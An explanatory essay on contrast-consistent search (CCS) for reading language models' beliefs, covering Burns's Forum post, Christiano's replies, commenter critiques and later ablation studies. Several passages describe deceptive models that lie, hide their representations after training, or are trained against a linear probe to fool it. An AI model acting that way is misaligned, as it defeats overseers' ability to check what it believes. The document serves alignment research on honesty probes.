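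His most ambitious inference is that if future models represent their beliefs much as current models represent truth-like features, CCS has a chance of finding those beliefs "without being biased toward" what a human would say. The loss doesn't refer to people, but it also doesn't favor the model's belief over human opinion, so training could settle on whichever consistent feature is easier to find. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) later found settings in which unsupervised methods pick up a different prominent feature instead of knowledge.

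### Whether the model will judge what it reads

Burns writes that CCS in its current form probably wouldn't find what GPT-n believes, and he gives three reasons. The simplest is that the method isn't reliable enough yet. This reason worries him least because he regards CCS as a prototype with plenty of room for easy improvements.

He takes more seriously the possibility that GPT-n won't compute whether an input sentence is true. He compares it to MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays board games such as chess and Go at a superhuman level. MuZero's superhuman concepts have no connection to language, so asking it questions in English would reveal nothing. GPT-n does process language, but some of its knowledge could be just as disconnected from the sentences it processes.

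Burns answers this with the hypothesis that GPT-n will represent whether superhuman statements are true in much the same way that current models represent features correlated with the truth of ordinary statements, or that developers will easily be able to change the model so that it does.

Burns supports the hypothesis with a thought experiment in which someone somehow has the correct answers to a set of very hard questions that GPT-n can answer but people can't. They write a prompt containing several of the questions, each followed by its correct answer, and then add a new question. Burns thinks that GPT-n, or a slightly modified version, would probably answer the new question correctly too, because a good text predictor would predict that the correct answers continue. To do that, the model has to infer that the writer gets such questions right, and representing whether the earlier answers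 were true helps it do so.

The second step is weaker, and Burns says it involves more subtleties. Even if GPT-n represents the truth of those answers, it might do so in a form too complicated for a small probe to read, which was Christiano's main doubt in the comments. GPT-n might also have had little training in representing such truths, because no superhuman writers contributed to the text it learned from. Burns suggests a prompt that leads the model to assign a reasonable probability to the text having a truthful superhuman author. If the model handles uncertainty about the author by simulating several possible ones, it would simulate this one too, and would need to represent what that author knows.

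He is more confident of the general point that getting a model to think about whether a statement is true should be much easier than getting it to say whether it is, and CCS requires only that the model think about it. In a reply to Christiano, he put the chance that his hypothesis was true at about 75–80%, but most of that came from the option of modifying the model. He was evidently much less sure that GPT-n would do this without help.

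### Choosing among truth-like features

Even if GPT-n represents its own view of each statement, it will presumably also represent what people would say, because it is trained to predict human text. CCS could find that instead, and Burns expects this to happen by default. He proposes to find all of the model's truth-like features and then identify the right one. This plan depends on four hypotheses.

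Burns argued that GPT-n would represent only a few truth-like features consistently across many inputs. When the model processes a statement, representing whether the statement is true and whether a human would think so may be useful. Representing whether Bill Gates in particular would agree would rarely be useful unless the prompt mentioned him. The model might be able to infer Gates's opinion, but Burns wasn't counting features that it represents only occasionally. Later critics argued that truth-like features are far more numerous than he assumed.

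Burns suggests, as a possibility, that researchers could find all the features with a low CCS loss by running CCS to find one, then repeatedly searching for another that is uncorrelated with those already found. Requiring zero correlation would cause a problem on ordinary questions, where a model's beliefs and human opinion should mostly agree. If they agree on 90% of a balanced set of questions, their correlation is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so a search that required zero correlation with human opinion would also reject the model's beliefs. The search would need a looser rule, or many questions on which the two differ.

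The post's earlier hypothesis is that GPT-n will represent whether what it reads is true, so one of the candidate features should be the statement's actual truth. If that holds, researchers would need only enough information to pick the right feature from a short list.

Burns measures that information in bits. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and a well-chosen question rules out half of the candidates. Choosing one of $N$ candidates therefore takes $\log_2 N$ bits. Two candidates need one bit and eight need three, which is the range Burns usually imagines. Even a list of 1,024 would need only ten:

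$$\log_2 1024 = 10, \qquad \text{because } 2^{10} = 1024$$

Each doubling of the list adds only one more bit, so Burns thinks producing the list might be almost the whole problem.

The number of bits researchers need doesn't measure how hard those bits are to get. Each has to come from a test that works without correct answers, so the plan looks much better with two candidates than with a thousand. If every test chose the right half of the list nine times out of ten, and the errors were independent, ten tests would all succeed only about 35% of the time ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$). A list of 1,024 would also require a search that had found all 1,024 features.

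**Researchers can choose the right feature without labels.** If the only two candidates are the model's belief and what a human would say, Burns proposes testing them on questions that only a superhuman model can answer. People don't know the answers, so the feature for human opinion should give probabilities near 50%, while the feature for the model's belief should give probabilities near 0% or 100%. Researchers would keep the more confident feature. To do this, they would only need to know that people can't answer the questions.

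The CCS loss might even make this choice by itself. Suppose 40 out of 100 contrast pairs come from such questions, and people know the answers to the other 60. On each of the 40 hard pairs, an ideal probe for human opinion gives 0.5 to both texts, which costs it a confidence loss of 0.25. Its average loss over all 100 pairs is

$$\frac{40 \times 0.25 + 60 \times 0}{100} = 0.10$$

An ideal probe for the model's belief would have a loss of zero, so training on the mixed set should favor it.

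A probe's probabilities can look more confident just because its weights are larger. If people would lean slightly toward one answer, large weights can turn that lean into a probability close to 0 or 1. The test therefore works only if the probabilities are well calibrated, and Burns and colleagues list calibration among the improvements still to make. The questions also need careful selection, because people often have confident opinions that are wrong, and on those topics the two features would give equally confident probabilities.

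Confidence also can't determine whether to use a probe or its mirror image, since outputs of 95% and 5% are equally far from 50%. After finding the model's belief, researchers would need one more bit of information to tell whether a high output means true or false. The compound sentences in the paper's appendix might provide it.

The case is harder if GPT-n also represents what a misaligned AI system would say. Such a system would presumably know as much as GPT-n, so the test based on human ignorance wouldn't expose it. Burns supposes that researchers have found the features for the misaligned system's answers and for GPT-n's beliefs but don't know which is which. They can still list the questions on which the two features disagree, which are exactly the ones the misaligned system lies about. He assumes that the simulated system must be "aware" of when it lies, because it lies deliberately.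 If so, its representations should predict the disagreements better than those behind GPT-n's beliefs, and researchers could measure the difference.

To do this, they would have to tell which activations belong to the simulated system and which to GPT-n's own belief, even though both are in the same network. Burns's short sketch doesn't explain how. He notes that the simulated system would probably not be "aware" of the test, because GPT-n would represent that system for its own purposes whether or not anyone planned to look for it. That makes the problem easier than catching a model that knows about the probe and tries to defeat it.

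Burns expects some of these hypotheses to be wrong and says the actual solution would presumably differ from his sketch. He uses such sketches to help him choose experiments. The paper's experiments test only part of the plan. They show that CCS can find at least one truth-like feature, but they don't test whether it can find several in the same model or whether anyone can choose among them.

### The two texts compared

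Of Burns's three worries about GPT-n, only the one about human opinion was new in the post. The paper had already listed the other two, reliability and whether the model judges what it reads, among its limitations.

Both texts also say that nobody had tested CCS on deceptive models. Burns and colleagues suggest in the paper that unsupervised methods may still work on such models, without adding the condition that the models' representations remain readable. Burns states that condition near the start of the Forum post.

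| Claim | Burns and colleagues, in the paper | Burns, in the Forum post |
|---|---|---|
| Truth versus human opinion | Describe the results as evidence about truth; neither test for human opinion nor list it as a limitation | Says the paper doesn't separate them; guesses that current models may represent only what a human would say |
| Truth versus the model's output | Test this with misleading prompts and with outputs much less accurate than CCS; admit that correct answers in the prefix had a similar effect | Cites the misleading prompts as evidence; leaves out the similar effect of correct answers |
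| Deception | Didn't test it; suggest that CCS may detect lies, perhaps after changes | Says the paper doesn't show it; assumes for his plan that the model doesn't obscure its representations |
| Reliability | List it as something to improve; keep the lowest-loss run of ten | Says CCS occasionally performs at chance and may be less consistent on autoregressive models |
| Superhuman knowledge | Motivate the method with answers people can't check; test it on datasets with known answers | Says the paper doesn't show it; predicts that future models will represent it in a readable form |
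| Whether the model evaluates the statement | Make this a condition for CCS and say it isn't clear when it holds | Treats it as a serious worry; expects that prompting or training can solve it |
| The meaning of "belief" | Put the word in quotation marks and don't define it; measure agreement with the datasets' answers | Says the paper doesn't show that current models have beliefs in a very meaningful sense; doubts that his plan needs a precise one |

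## What ICLR reviewers and forum readers asked for

The ICLR reviews of the CCS paper are on OpenReview, the conference's public reviewing site, but they weren't accessible for this comparison, so it doesn't cover what the reviewers asked for. The paper was accepted as a poster. According to Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2023 Venue Overview*, the conference accepted 1,575 of 4,955 submissions, 1,204 of them as posters and the other 371 in two higher tiers, labeled the top 25% and the top 5%.

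ICLR told reviewers that the chairs would rely heavily on their reviews and that good reviews also help authors improve their work. According to Paper Copilot, the review form had ratings for correctness, technical novelty and empirical novelty, and reviewers also wrote about each submission's strengths, weaknesses, clarity and reproducibility. None of these headings concerns whether a method would still work on much more capable models. A reviewer could have raised that as a weakness, but the poster decision doesn't show whether anyone did.

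### The two preprints

Comparing the two arXiv versions of the paper by Burns and colleagues is an unreliable way to recover the reviewers' requests. The first preprint appeared in December, after the reviews, so it may already have included changes that reviewers wanted. Isolating those changes would require comparing it with the September submission. By the time of the second version, in March 2024, the authors had also had more than a year of forum comments and follow-up experiments to respond to. The arXiv history gives only the dates and the file sizes, which grew from 1,486 to 5,120 kilobytes, an increase that larger images alone could explain.

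The introduction's wording changed from "suggests" to "serves as a proof of concept", which is closer to how Burns had described CCS to alignment researchers from the start. In his Forum post, fifteen months before the change, he had called it a prototype that shows this sort of thing is possible at all, so the new wording isn't necessarily a concession to critics.

The abstract on the conference website is less cautious than the revised text. Burns and colleagues still describe the method there as "purely unsupervised", a phrase they removed from the caption to the opening figure.

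Dropping the division from the normalization formula could affect results, because the first version used separate standard deviations for the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts. That formula appears in a copy of the method section that a Forum reader pasted into the comments under the post. If both groups had shared one standard deviation per coordinate, dropping the division would have mattered little, because a linear probe can make up for a shared scale by changing its weights, but not for separate ones.

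Suppose that, after the averages are subtracted, a coordinate is 2 or −2 in the "Yes" texts and 1 or −1 in the "No" texts, and is positive when the text is true. A probe with weight 1 and no added constant gives a true "Yes" text a probability of 0.88 and its false partner 0.27. These add up to 1.15, so the consistency loss is about 0.02. Dividing by the standard deviations first changes the values to 1 and −1 and the probabilities to 0.73 and 0.27, which removes the consistency loss. The older formula, which includes this division, can therefore make a feature look more consistent than the newer one does. Anyone who repeats the experiments should say which version they used.

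None of these changes answers the main objections from the Forum, which were mostly about future models.

### Christiano's exchange with Burns

Paul Christiano, whom Burns thanks in the post for helpful discussions, left a long comment under it. He mostly agreed with the post, and he thought models would more likely than not represent truth simply enough to read, at least for some time after they passed human level. But he thought Burns had overemphasized the absence of labels.

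Christiano's argument starts from supervised probes, trained on labeled answers with regularization, a standard penalty on complexity. Such a probe might learn to predict what people would believe instead of what is true. But if the model represents truth as a single direction, the honest probe is just one weighted sum, and almost any strategy for imitating human judgment would be more complicated. The penalty should then favor the honest probe. CCS, too, finds the truth only if the model happens to represent it simply. Christiano therefore considered how simply models represent truth a more important question than whether to use supervised or unsupervised methods.

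For the same reason, he worried less than Burns did about a probe finding some other truth-like feature. A linear probe seemed far simpler to him than one that calculates answers that look true, and he expected stricter consistency checks to rule out anything in between. This seems too quick, because a model that predicts human text has probably already computed what a human would say, and if it represents the result as a direction, a linear probe can read that too. Burns wrote in his reply that current models do seem to represent human opinion roughly linearly. If so, a probe's simplicity doesn't show whether it has found truth or human opinion.

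Christiano did think leaving out labels was useful for validation. He argued that adding any available labels could only make the method more likely to work, but a probe that needs them to get good results has probably overfitted. For example, if a probe trained without labels agrees with 90% of the answers people later check, training on labels can't explain the agreement. A probe that reaches 90% only after training on those answers may have learned the habits of the people who wrote them.

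Burns largely accepted this, and said he had probably misunderstood slightly why other researchers weren't more excited about unsupervised methods. Christiano had also wondered about the reverse approach of training on labels and then checking for consistency. Burns didn't think that would add much information, and he was probably right, since a probe for human opinion would also pass most consistency checks.

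Burns defended a broader idea of what unsupervised methods could do. Clustering, which groups data by similarity, needs a simple representation of truth. Burns wanted to collect enough properties of truth that only the truth would satisfy them all, and he doubted that human oversight would help much with that. He added that CCS doesn't strictly need a linear representation, because the probe can be a small neural network, which seemed to perform about as well but less reliably in some preliminary experiments. He said he was mainly arguing against approaches that rely heavily on human feedback, such as debate and amplification, and less against Christiano's current thinking on ELK.

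Burns and Christiano disagreed more about models that know things people don't. Christiano accepted Burns's prediction that GPT-n would continue a list of correct superhuman answers with another correct one, and that it would in some sense represent their truth. But he doubted that reading the truth out of the model would be simpler than reading out whatever answer does best on the training objective. For a model trained on human text, that answer is often what a person would write.

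Burns replied by comparing truth to sentiment. Current models represent in a simple way whether a text is positive or negative, and he expected future models to represent truth similarly. He asked Christiano for a specific difference between the two. One difference is that human writers know the sentiment of what they write, so a model can learn it from ordinary text, but no human writer knows the answers to superhuman questions. The model would have to connect its own knowledge to sentences without examples of anyone doing so. Christiano had said at the start of his comment that this connection worried him most.

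He wanted to see the method tried on models that hadn't learned from true sentences at all, such as networks that play Go. That would be a hard test, because a network that has only ever seen boards can't process a contrast pair such as "Black is winning" and "White is winning". Researchers would need some other kind of pair. Burns said he was already working on this sort of problem.

Burns gave his hypothesis a 75–80% probability and guessed that Christiano might give it about 60%, so their estimates were probably not far apart.

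Christiano was also more tentative than Burns about the paper's results. He was not surprised that CCS could compete with zero-shot prompting. A model has to compute its answer before writing it, so its activations should contain a clean feature very similar to the coming output. A probe that matches the output's accuracy could just be detecting that feature. Christiano concluded that the focus should be on how far CCS beats zero-shot prompting.

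Burns agreed that such features would exist. He was surprised to find one without labels, because he would have expected to need a supervised probe. This is a fair defense of CCS as a search method, but it doesn't show that a model has knowledge that is missing from its outputs. Christiano's standard is the right one for judging that claim.

Christiano then estimated that CCS covers about half of the gap between zero-shot prompting and logistic regression. That is too generous. Measured from the paper's average for ordinary zero-shot prompting, the share is

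$$\frac{71.2-62.8}{83.7-62.8} \approx 40\%,$$

and from the calibrated baseline it is only the quarter mentioned earlier. Averages also hide large differences between models. From ordinary zero-shot prompting, CCS covers more than half of the gap on DeBERTa and T5 but only a tenth of it on RoBERTa. With the calibrated baseline, T5 is the only model where it comes close to half. Burns didn't correct the figure in his reply.

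The remaining gap is hard to interpret. Christiano wrote that if logistic regression only recovered the model's honest answers, leaving half the gap open would look like a negative result. But it probably also learns what a dataset's creators were looking for. A mixed film review could count as positive or negative depending on where the creators drew the line, and only a probe trained on their labels can learn where that line is. If conventions like this accounted for 8 of the 16.5 points between calibrated zero-shot and logistic regression, CCS would have covered 4 of the other 8.5 points, or 47%. Logistic regression could also be too low a ceiling, because a linear probe misses anything the model represents in a more complicated form.

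Christiano also disagreed with Burns's view that the method was unreliable only because it hadn't been refined. He argued that if the question is how simply models represent truth, the accuracy of a simple probe is part of the answer. Burns replied that the paper's main questions hadn't included how future models would represent truth on superhuman questions.

### Training a model against the probe

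Another commenter regretted that Burns was willing to rely on incidental properties of neural networks, because a method built on them might work at first but would probably fail once developers started to optimize against it. The commenter was most concerned about developers training a model to score better on the probe, and less about a model manipulating its own thoughts to fool it.

A linear probe is easy to fool in this way. Suppose it gives a statement a probability of 0.12, so the weighted sum inside the sigmoid is about −2. If developers reward the model whenever the probe's output rises, training can shift the activations along the one direction the probe measures until the sum is +2 and the probability is 0.88, without making the model more honest.

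Burns agreed that his proposal wouldn't survive this and said he had forgotten to mention the point, but it didn't bother him much. He thought that reading a model's beliefs without optimizing against the reading was a natural part of the problem, easier than the whole but still with much of its difficulty. He also thought that solving this part could give people something like a trustworthy superintelligent oracle, a system that answers questions. The commenter had already granted that such a method would remain useful for testing other techniques, as long as nobody optimized against it too hard.

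This restriction is harder to keep than it sounds. In reply to another reader, Burns suggested two ways to get from yes-no questions to open-ended text. The first was to have the model write many drafts and keep those that pass a method like CCS. The second was to train a model to write text that looks useful to people and that a method like CCS classifies as correct. Burns had agreed that the proposal, in its current form, couldn't withstand this second kind of training.

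Using a probe to pick among drafts puts some pressure on the probe, even if the model was never trained against it. Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers to a very hard question and only 10 are correct. A probe that accepts 80% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones would keep 8 correct answers and about 50 wrong ones.

### Whether to call it unsupervised

The reader who prompted those suggestions thought "contrastive" described CCS more precisely than "unsupervised", because the method needs pairs of texts that contrast in the right way. Finding such pairs would generally be as hard as labeling the data, but it is easy for yes-no questions, because anyone can write both answers without knowing which is right. The reader didn't expect a set of yes-no questions to give reliable answers to open-ended ones in practice, and considered supervision the more general tool.

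If nothing is known about the two texts in a pair, there are four possibilities: both are true, both are false, only the first is true, or only the second is true. Knowing that they are contradictory answers to a clear-cut question rules out two of these, which is one bit of information. A label supplies the second bit. CCS works without the label, but it still starts with half of the information needed to settle each pair, and that half comes from how a person wrote the question.

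With open-ended questions, both answers in a pair can be false, as with "The wind causes the tides" and "Earthquakes cause the tides." The CCS training objective would still favor labeling one of them true.

Burns answered that the method was both contrastive and unsupervised, and that researchers had used similar contrasts in supervised work before. He thought yes-no questions already contained the core difficulty. Calling the method unsupervised is defensible if the word means that it was trained without labels for the correct answers. The word could still mislead readers who take it to mean that CCS can learn truth from any text.

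### How many features look like truth

One commenter called Burns's short list of truth-like features overly optimistic and constructed an example with vastly more.

Suppose a model has three activations and reads three statements. The first statement gives the activations (1, 0, 0), the second (0, 1, 0) and the third (0, 0, 1). Negating a statement reverses the sign, so the negation of the first gives (−1, 0, 0). Any probe whose weights are all 1 or −1 then gives each statement and its negation opposite answers. A probe with weights (1, 1, 1) classifies all three statements as true, while one with weights (1, −1, 1) classifies the second as false. Multiplying the weights by 5 makes the probabilities about 0.99 and 0.01, which brings the CCS loss close to zero.

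There are eight such probes for three statements, and $2^{d}$ for $d$ statements and a model with $d$ activations. Subtracting the averages for "Yes" and "No" texts would remove only the two probes that give every question the same answer, leaving even those that are wrong about nearly everything. Language models have thousands of activations per layer, so choosing the right probe could take thousands of bits. Burns usually imagined it would take one to three.

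The commenter didn't think real models store facts like this, but a model might plausibly store facts in groups, such as the claims that Democrats accept and Republicans don't. A direction could then reverse its answers on one group without changing the rest. Ten groups that can be reversed independently give $2^{10}$, or 1,024, truth-like directions, and a hundred groups give $2^{100}$. The commenter thought numbers of that size were likely in real language models.

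A second commenter objected that a network can't have that many features, since it has to compute them with a limited number of parameters. If depth grows with the logarithm of width, as some research recommends, the number of parameters and the number of features both grow roughly as $d^{2}\log d$, far slower than $2^{d}$. The first commenter replied that "feature" here meant any direction with a low CCS loss, whether or not the network used it.

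Both of them could be right, because Burns's plan uses each meaning at a different step. He predicts that GPT-n will *represent* few truth-like features, and the limit on parameters makes that easier to believe. But he proposes to *find* them by running a search like CCS repeatedly, and such a search returns any direction with a low loss. If most of those directions are arbitrary combinations of facts, the list of results will be useless even if the model computes only two versions of the truth. The plan would need some way to recognize directions that the model uses.

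The first commenter suggested a workaround that doesn't require identifying the model's belief. To check whether a plan's outcome is bad, people could look for any consistent feature that separates it from obviously good outcomes, and reject the plan if they find one. The model's own belief would be among these features, so a plan the model believes is bad should never pass. Some good plans would also be rejected because a person would wrongly think them bad. But with $2^{d}$ directions to choose from, at least one will separate almost any outcome from the good ones, so almost every plan would be rejected. The commenter recognized that the search would have to exclude uninteresting features, for example by preferring simple or prominent ones, but this again requires telling which directions matter.

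### What readers wanted explained and tested

One reader liked the strategy in the post but was confused by its description of the experiment. To understand what it meant to answer each question both "yes" and "no", this reader had to dig through the paper's appendix and ask a friend. Burns had deliberately kept the post's description of CCS short and referred readers to the paper and his Twitter thread. The thread summarizes the motivation and results but doesn't explain how the method works. It also leaves out the post's most important warning, that CCS might find human opinion.

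The same reader remarked that most of the post doesn't depend on whether the experiment made sense. That is true of the plan for GPT-n, which rests on predictions, but Burns's claim that unsupervised methods now look feasible does depend on the experiment, which is the evidence for it.

A blogger gave LessWrong readers a fuller explanation in two reviews cross-posted from a Substack newsletter. In the first, the blogger wrote that solving ELK would be a far greater achievement than any other in AI safety, since people could then ask an AI system whether it was planning to kill them. In the second, the blogger raised reservations, including the doubts discussed earlier about the misleading prompts and the prompting baseline, and left open whether CCS's main results could be improved or the method put to productive use.

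The blogger had also asked Burns by email whether the method might be finding some strange feature that happens to be consistent. Burns replied that, empirically, it seemed to work, which satisfied the blogger. This is a good answer for most strange features, because an arbitrary division of the statements wouldn't match the correct answers 71% of the time. But it doesn't rule out that the method is finding human opinion, which would match the correct answers very well.

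Several readers proposed ways to separate the two. One suggested checking implications as well as negations. If a probe gives a probability of 0.9 to "P" and 0.9 to "if P, then Q", it should give at least 0.8 to "Q":

$$p(Q) \geq p(P) + p(P \rightarrow Q) - 1$$

The reader expected a superhuman model's own beliefs to pass such tests more often than its representation of human beliefs would, and thought the rules could be added directly to the CCS loss. This might work, since people often hold inconsistent beliefs, but only if the model represents those inconsistencies faithfully. If it represents human beliefs as more consistent than they are, the tests will have less to detect.

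Another reader asked whether a language model would have any reason to represent the truth rather than the worldview of the most accurate human authors. A probe that found this worldview could answer new questions well and still repeat the mistakes that even careful writers share. Burns thought the concern was probably right by default in many settings. But he expected that representing the truth would improve a model's predictions in at least some others, such as when a prompt already contains correct superhuman answers, and he thought that would be reason enough for the model to represent it.

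Burns credits Beth Barnes with the post's test for human opinion, which uses questions that only a superhuman model can answer. When a commenter objected that people can be confident and wrong, Burns replied that researchers would pick questions on which they know people have no real opinion. The commenter then agreed that the strategy might "just work", but raised a harder case. A deceptive model that understands its situation might do well in training and afterwards produce only activations that match human beliefs, leaving nothing for the test to detect. The post excludes this case by assuming that GPT-n doesn't try to obscure its representations, and the commenter acknowledged that it was close to a worst case.

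Two other suggestions were for new experiments on existing models. The first was to collect scientific claims that were still undecided but likely to be settled soon, and have CCS predict the outcomes. This would address the lack of good tests for superhuman knowledge that Burns complained about in the post. It would also be stricter than the paper's evaluation, because researchers would have to decide which group was "true" before anyone knew the answers, and so couldn't score both labelings and keep the better one. They would need a fair number of claims, because even with 100 the standard error is about 5 percentage points, and an accuracy of 60% would be only two standard errors better than guessing.

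The second concerned inverse scaling, where larger models do worse than smaller ones. Asked what happens if you break a mirror, a small model might answer that the glass shatters, and a large one that you get seven years of bad luck. The larger model may just be better at imitating people. A group of readers wanted to use CCS to check whether the larger model's internal representation of truth had improved even though its answers had got worse. This would test the paper's central idea better than the absurd prefixes did, because the false answers would come from the model's ordinary behavior. A good result would still be ambiguous, since the probe could have found what an educated person would say about mirrors.

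Burns also described in the comments how he had arrived at CCS. For a while, his experiments showed no sign of working. The first version that sometimes worked used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. A good direction was often among the top two but not always the first, and he saw no strong reason why the direction with the most variation should matter to the model. He switched to another clustering method that ignores scale, and only later came to think of the method as a search for consistency. The paper reverses this order, presenting the logic of negation first and the clustering methods as alternatives.

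### What each audience could check

The Forum readers mostly looked for cases in which the plan would fail and asked for experiments on models and questions that the paper didn't cover. They paid much less attention to the paper's numbers in these exchanges, and the one summary figure that Christiano offered was too favorable to CCS. The ICLR review form covered correctness, novelty and reproducibility, which would have directed reviewers to the experiments, but what they actually questioned would have to be checked in the OpenReview record.

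Forum readers could also see Burns's warning about human opinion, but they had to read the paper to learn how CCS worked or how much its accuracy varied between models.

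## Whether the consistency loss and the absence of labels explain the accuracy

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) uses pairs of texts that give opposite answers and a loss that favors consistent, confident probabilities for them. In their abstract, Burns and colleagues credit the loss, writing that the method works by finding a direction with the logical properties of truth. But they also tried two methods that use the same pairs without that loss, and both were nearly as accurate as CCS.

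### Clustering the pairs

Both methods are versions of contrastive representation clustering (CRC). They subtract the normalized activations of each "No" text from those of its "Yes" partner:

$$c_i = \tilde{\phi}(x_i^{+}) - \tilde{\phi}(x_i^{-})$$

The two texts are nearly identical except that one is true and the other false, so the difference between them should mostly reflect truth. It should point one way when the answer is yes and the opposite way when the answer is no. Sorting the differences into two clusters then separates the yes answers from the no answers, although, as with CCS, it doesn't show which cluster means yes.

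CRC-TPC sorts questions by their differences along the top principal component, the direction in which the differences vary most. Suppose four questions give the differences (2, 0.3), (−2, 0.1), (1.8, −0.2) and (−1.8, −0.2). Nearly all the variation is in the first coordinate, so the method puts the first and third questions in one group and the second and fourth in the other.

Variance is a questionable guide to what matters in a network, because later layers can scale any direction up or down. CRC-BSS, short for bimodal salience search, therefore ignores scale. It looks for a direction $\theta$ along which the differences form two tight, well-separated clumps, by minimizing

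$$L(\theta) = \frac{\text{var}\{\theta^{T}c_i \mid \theta^{T}c_i < 0\} + \text{var}\{\theta^{T}c_i \mid \theta^{T}c_i \geq 0\}}{\text{var}\{\theta^{T}c_i\}}$$

The scores −2.1, −1.9, 1.9 and 2.1 have a variance of 0.01 within each clump and 4.01 overall, which gives a loss of about 0.005. The evenly spread scores −3, −1, 1 and 3 have a loss of 0.4. Multiplying all the scores by ten changes neither loss.

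Burns developed CCS from these clustering methods. The table gives their accuracy and that of CCS as percentages averaged over all datasets and prompts.

| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CRC-TPC | CRC-BSS | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 64.6 | 62.6 | 62.1 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 76.5 | 76.8 | 78.5 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 59.9 | 60.7 | 61.7 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 66.7 | 69.7 | 71.5 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 78.3 | 79.3 | 82.1 |
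| **Mean of these five** | **67.2** | **69.2** | **69.8** | **71.2** |
| T0 | 90.5 | 58.9 | 76.7 | 77.6 |

On average, CRC-BSS was 1.4 points less accurate than CCS, and CRC-TPC was 2.0 points less accurate. Both beat CCS on RoBERTa, but CRC-TPC did badly on T0. The prefix of absurd answers made little difference to their averages, with CRC-TPC staying at 69.2% and CRC-BSS falling to 68.6%. So most of any resistance CCS has to that prefix doesn't depend on the CCS loss.

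### The case for the contrast pairs

Scott Emmons, a machine learning researcher, argued on LessWrong that the contrast pairs account for almost all of the method's performance. Other researchers had repeatedly told him that CCS worked because of its consistency loss, and he had heard almost no mention of the pairs. He pointed out that two clustering methods, CRC-TPC and CRC-BSS, reach 97% and 98% of CCS's accuracy. He thought even the small remaining gap might come from a constant added in the CCS probe rather than from the consistency loss. The constant can shift the boundary between the probe's two groups, while the clustering methods always divide at zero.

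Those percentages make the methods look more alike than they are, since random guessing would reach 70% of CCS's accuracy. CCS improves on calibrated zero-shot prompting by 4.0 percentage points, CRC-BSS by 2.6 and CRC-TPC by 2.0. CCS's accuracy also varies less with the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points across prompts, compared with 4.3 for CRC-BSS and 4.7 for CRC-TPC.

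A better reply to Emmons is that the clustering methods search for consistency too. EleutherAI shows this in its write-up of VINC-S, an attempt to improve on CCS, using a standard identity about variance. If $A$ is the "Yes" text's score along some direction and $B$ is the "No" text's score, then

$$\text{Var}(A - B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A, B)$$

CRC-TPC picks the direction that makes the left side largest. The two variances on the right are large when scores lie far from zero, which resembles confidence. The covariance term increases the total when $A$ tends to be high where $B$ is low, which resembles consistency. For example, suppose the "Yes" texts of two questions score 1 and −1. The variance of the differences is 4 if the matching "No" texts score −1 and 1, but zero if they also score 1 and −1.

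Emmons himself noted that his method implicitly searches for consistency, and credited the point to Nora Belrose of EleutherAI. This weakens his comparison, because results from such a method can't show that consistency is unimportant. A cleaner test would keep the contrast pairs and drop the consistency term.

### Taking the loss apart

In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) ran this test on Llama-2-7b, an open model from Meta. They trained probes with the full loss, with the confidence term alone and with the consistency term alone, using 30 random starting points. The table gives the average accuracy in percent at the answer token on five datasets, which they chose because CCS worked well on them.

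| Dataset | Full CCS loss | Confidence only | Consistency only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 | 100 | 66 |
| Spanish–English translation | 99 | 96 | 64 |
| Cities | 99 | 98 | 70 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 | 94 | 67 |
| IMDB film reviews | 87 | 81 | 60 |
| **Mean** | **95.6** | **93.8** | **65.4** |

Leaving out the consistency term lowers accuracy by less than 2 points on average, while leaving out the confidence term lowers it by 30. Burns and his co-authors introduced the confidence term mainly to rule out a probe that always outputs 0.5. Schouten and Bloem tried to rule out that probe in other ways, by fixing the length of the weight vector and removing directions in which the training data don't vary, but neither change made up for the missing term.

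They explain the result by the directions each term favors. A weight vector of fixed length can push probabilities toward 0 or 1 only if it points along directions in which the activations vary a lot, so the confidence term favors those directions. The consistency term favors directions in which the activations hardly vary, because every output there is near 0.5 and any two outputs add up to about 1. On the film reviews, confidence-only probes did lie close to the top principal component, and consistency-only probes had almost no overlap with the leading components.

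So Emmons was right that the logic of negation isn't the main source of the accuracy, but the pairs aren't sufficient to produce it. All three versions of the loss used the same pairs, and one of them got only 65%. The experiment also differs from the original in ways that probably helped the confidence-only probes. These probes had no added constant, and their raw scores average zero after normalization, so they couldn't satisfy the confidence term by labeling every text false. Their confidence term was also symmetrical, rewarding probabilities near 1 as well as near 0.

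Schouten and Bloem conclude that the important property is *relative* consistency, meaning that the sum of the two scores in a pair should be small compared with the scores themselves. Scores of 2 and −1.8 sum to 0.2, while scores of 0.01 and 0.02 sum to 0.03. The second pair is more consistent in absolute terms but less consistent in relative terms, because 0.03 is larger than either of its scores. Schouten and Bloem's methods based on this idea calculate a direction directly, without random starts, and perform about as well as CCS.

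Their experiments include the best evidence that the choice of objective still matters. When they took activations from the answer token, CRC-TPC matched CCS almost exactly on the five datasets in the table. When they took them from the period token after the answer, CRC-TPC's accuracy fell to 56% on comparisons, 51% on cities and 53% on Amazon reviews, while CCS had median accuracies of 92%, 98% and 93%. On the other two datasets, CRC-TPC still performed about as well as CCS. Apparently truth is usually the largest difference between the two texts' activations at the answer token, but one token later another difference can be larger. Burns and his co-authors ended their texts with the answer in their main experiments, so they compared the methods at the position that suits CRC-TPC best.

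EleutherAI's experience with VINC-S also casts doubt on the consistency term. VINC-S stands for variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision, four terms whose weights the team could choose. Invariance means that paraphrases of a statement should get similar scores. The team tested probes on the Quirky Models benchmark, whose models answer truthfully when the prompt contains the name Alice and make systematic errors when it contains Bob. They trained each probe on easy questions with Alice, tested it on hard ones with Bob, and measured the AUROC, the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one.

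The best settings all included the variance term and excluded negation consistency, and they reached 0.648 averaged over all layers. The CRC probe, which weights variance and negation consistency equally, reached 0.611. Taking the difference between the average activations of labeled true and false statements gave 0.63. EleutherAI calls all these effects small and the project largely unsuccessful, so the results only suggest that the consistency term did harm. The contrast pairs seemed to matter even after training, because the probes often worked well only when the team subtracted one text's score from the other's.

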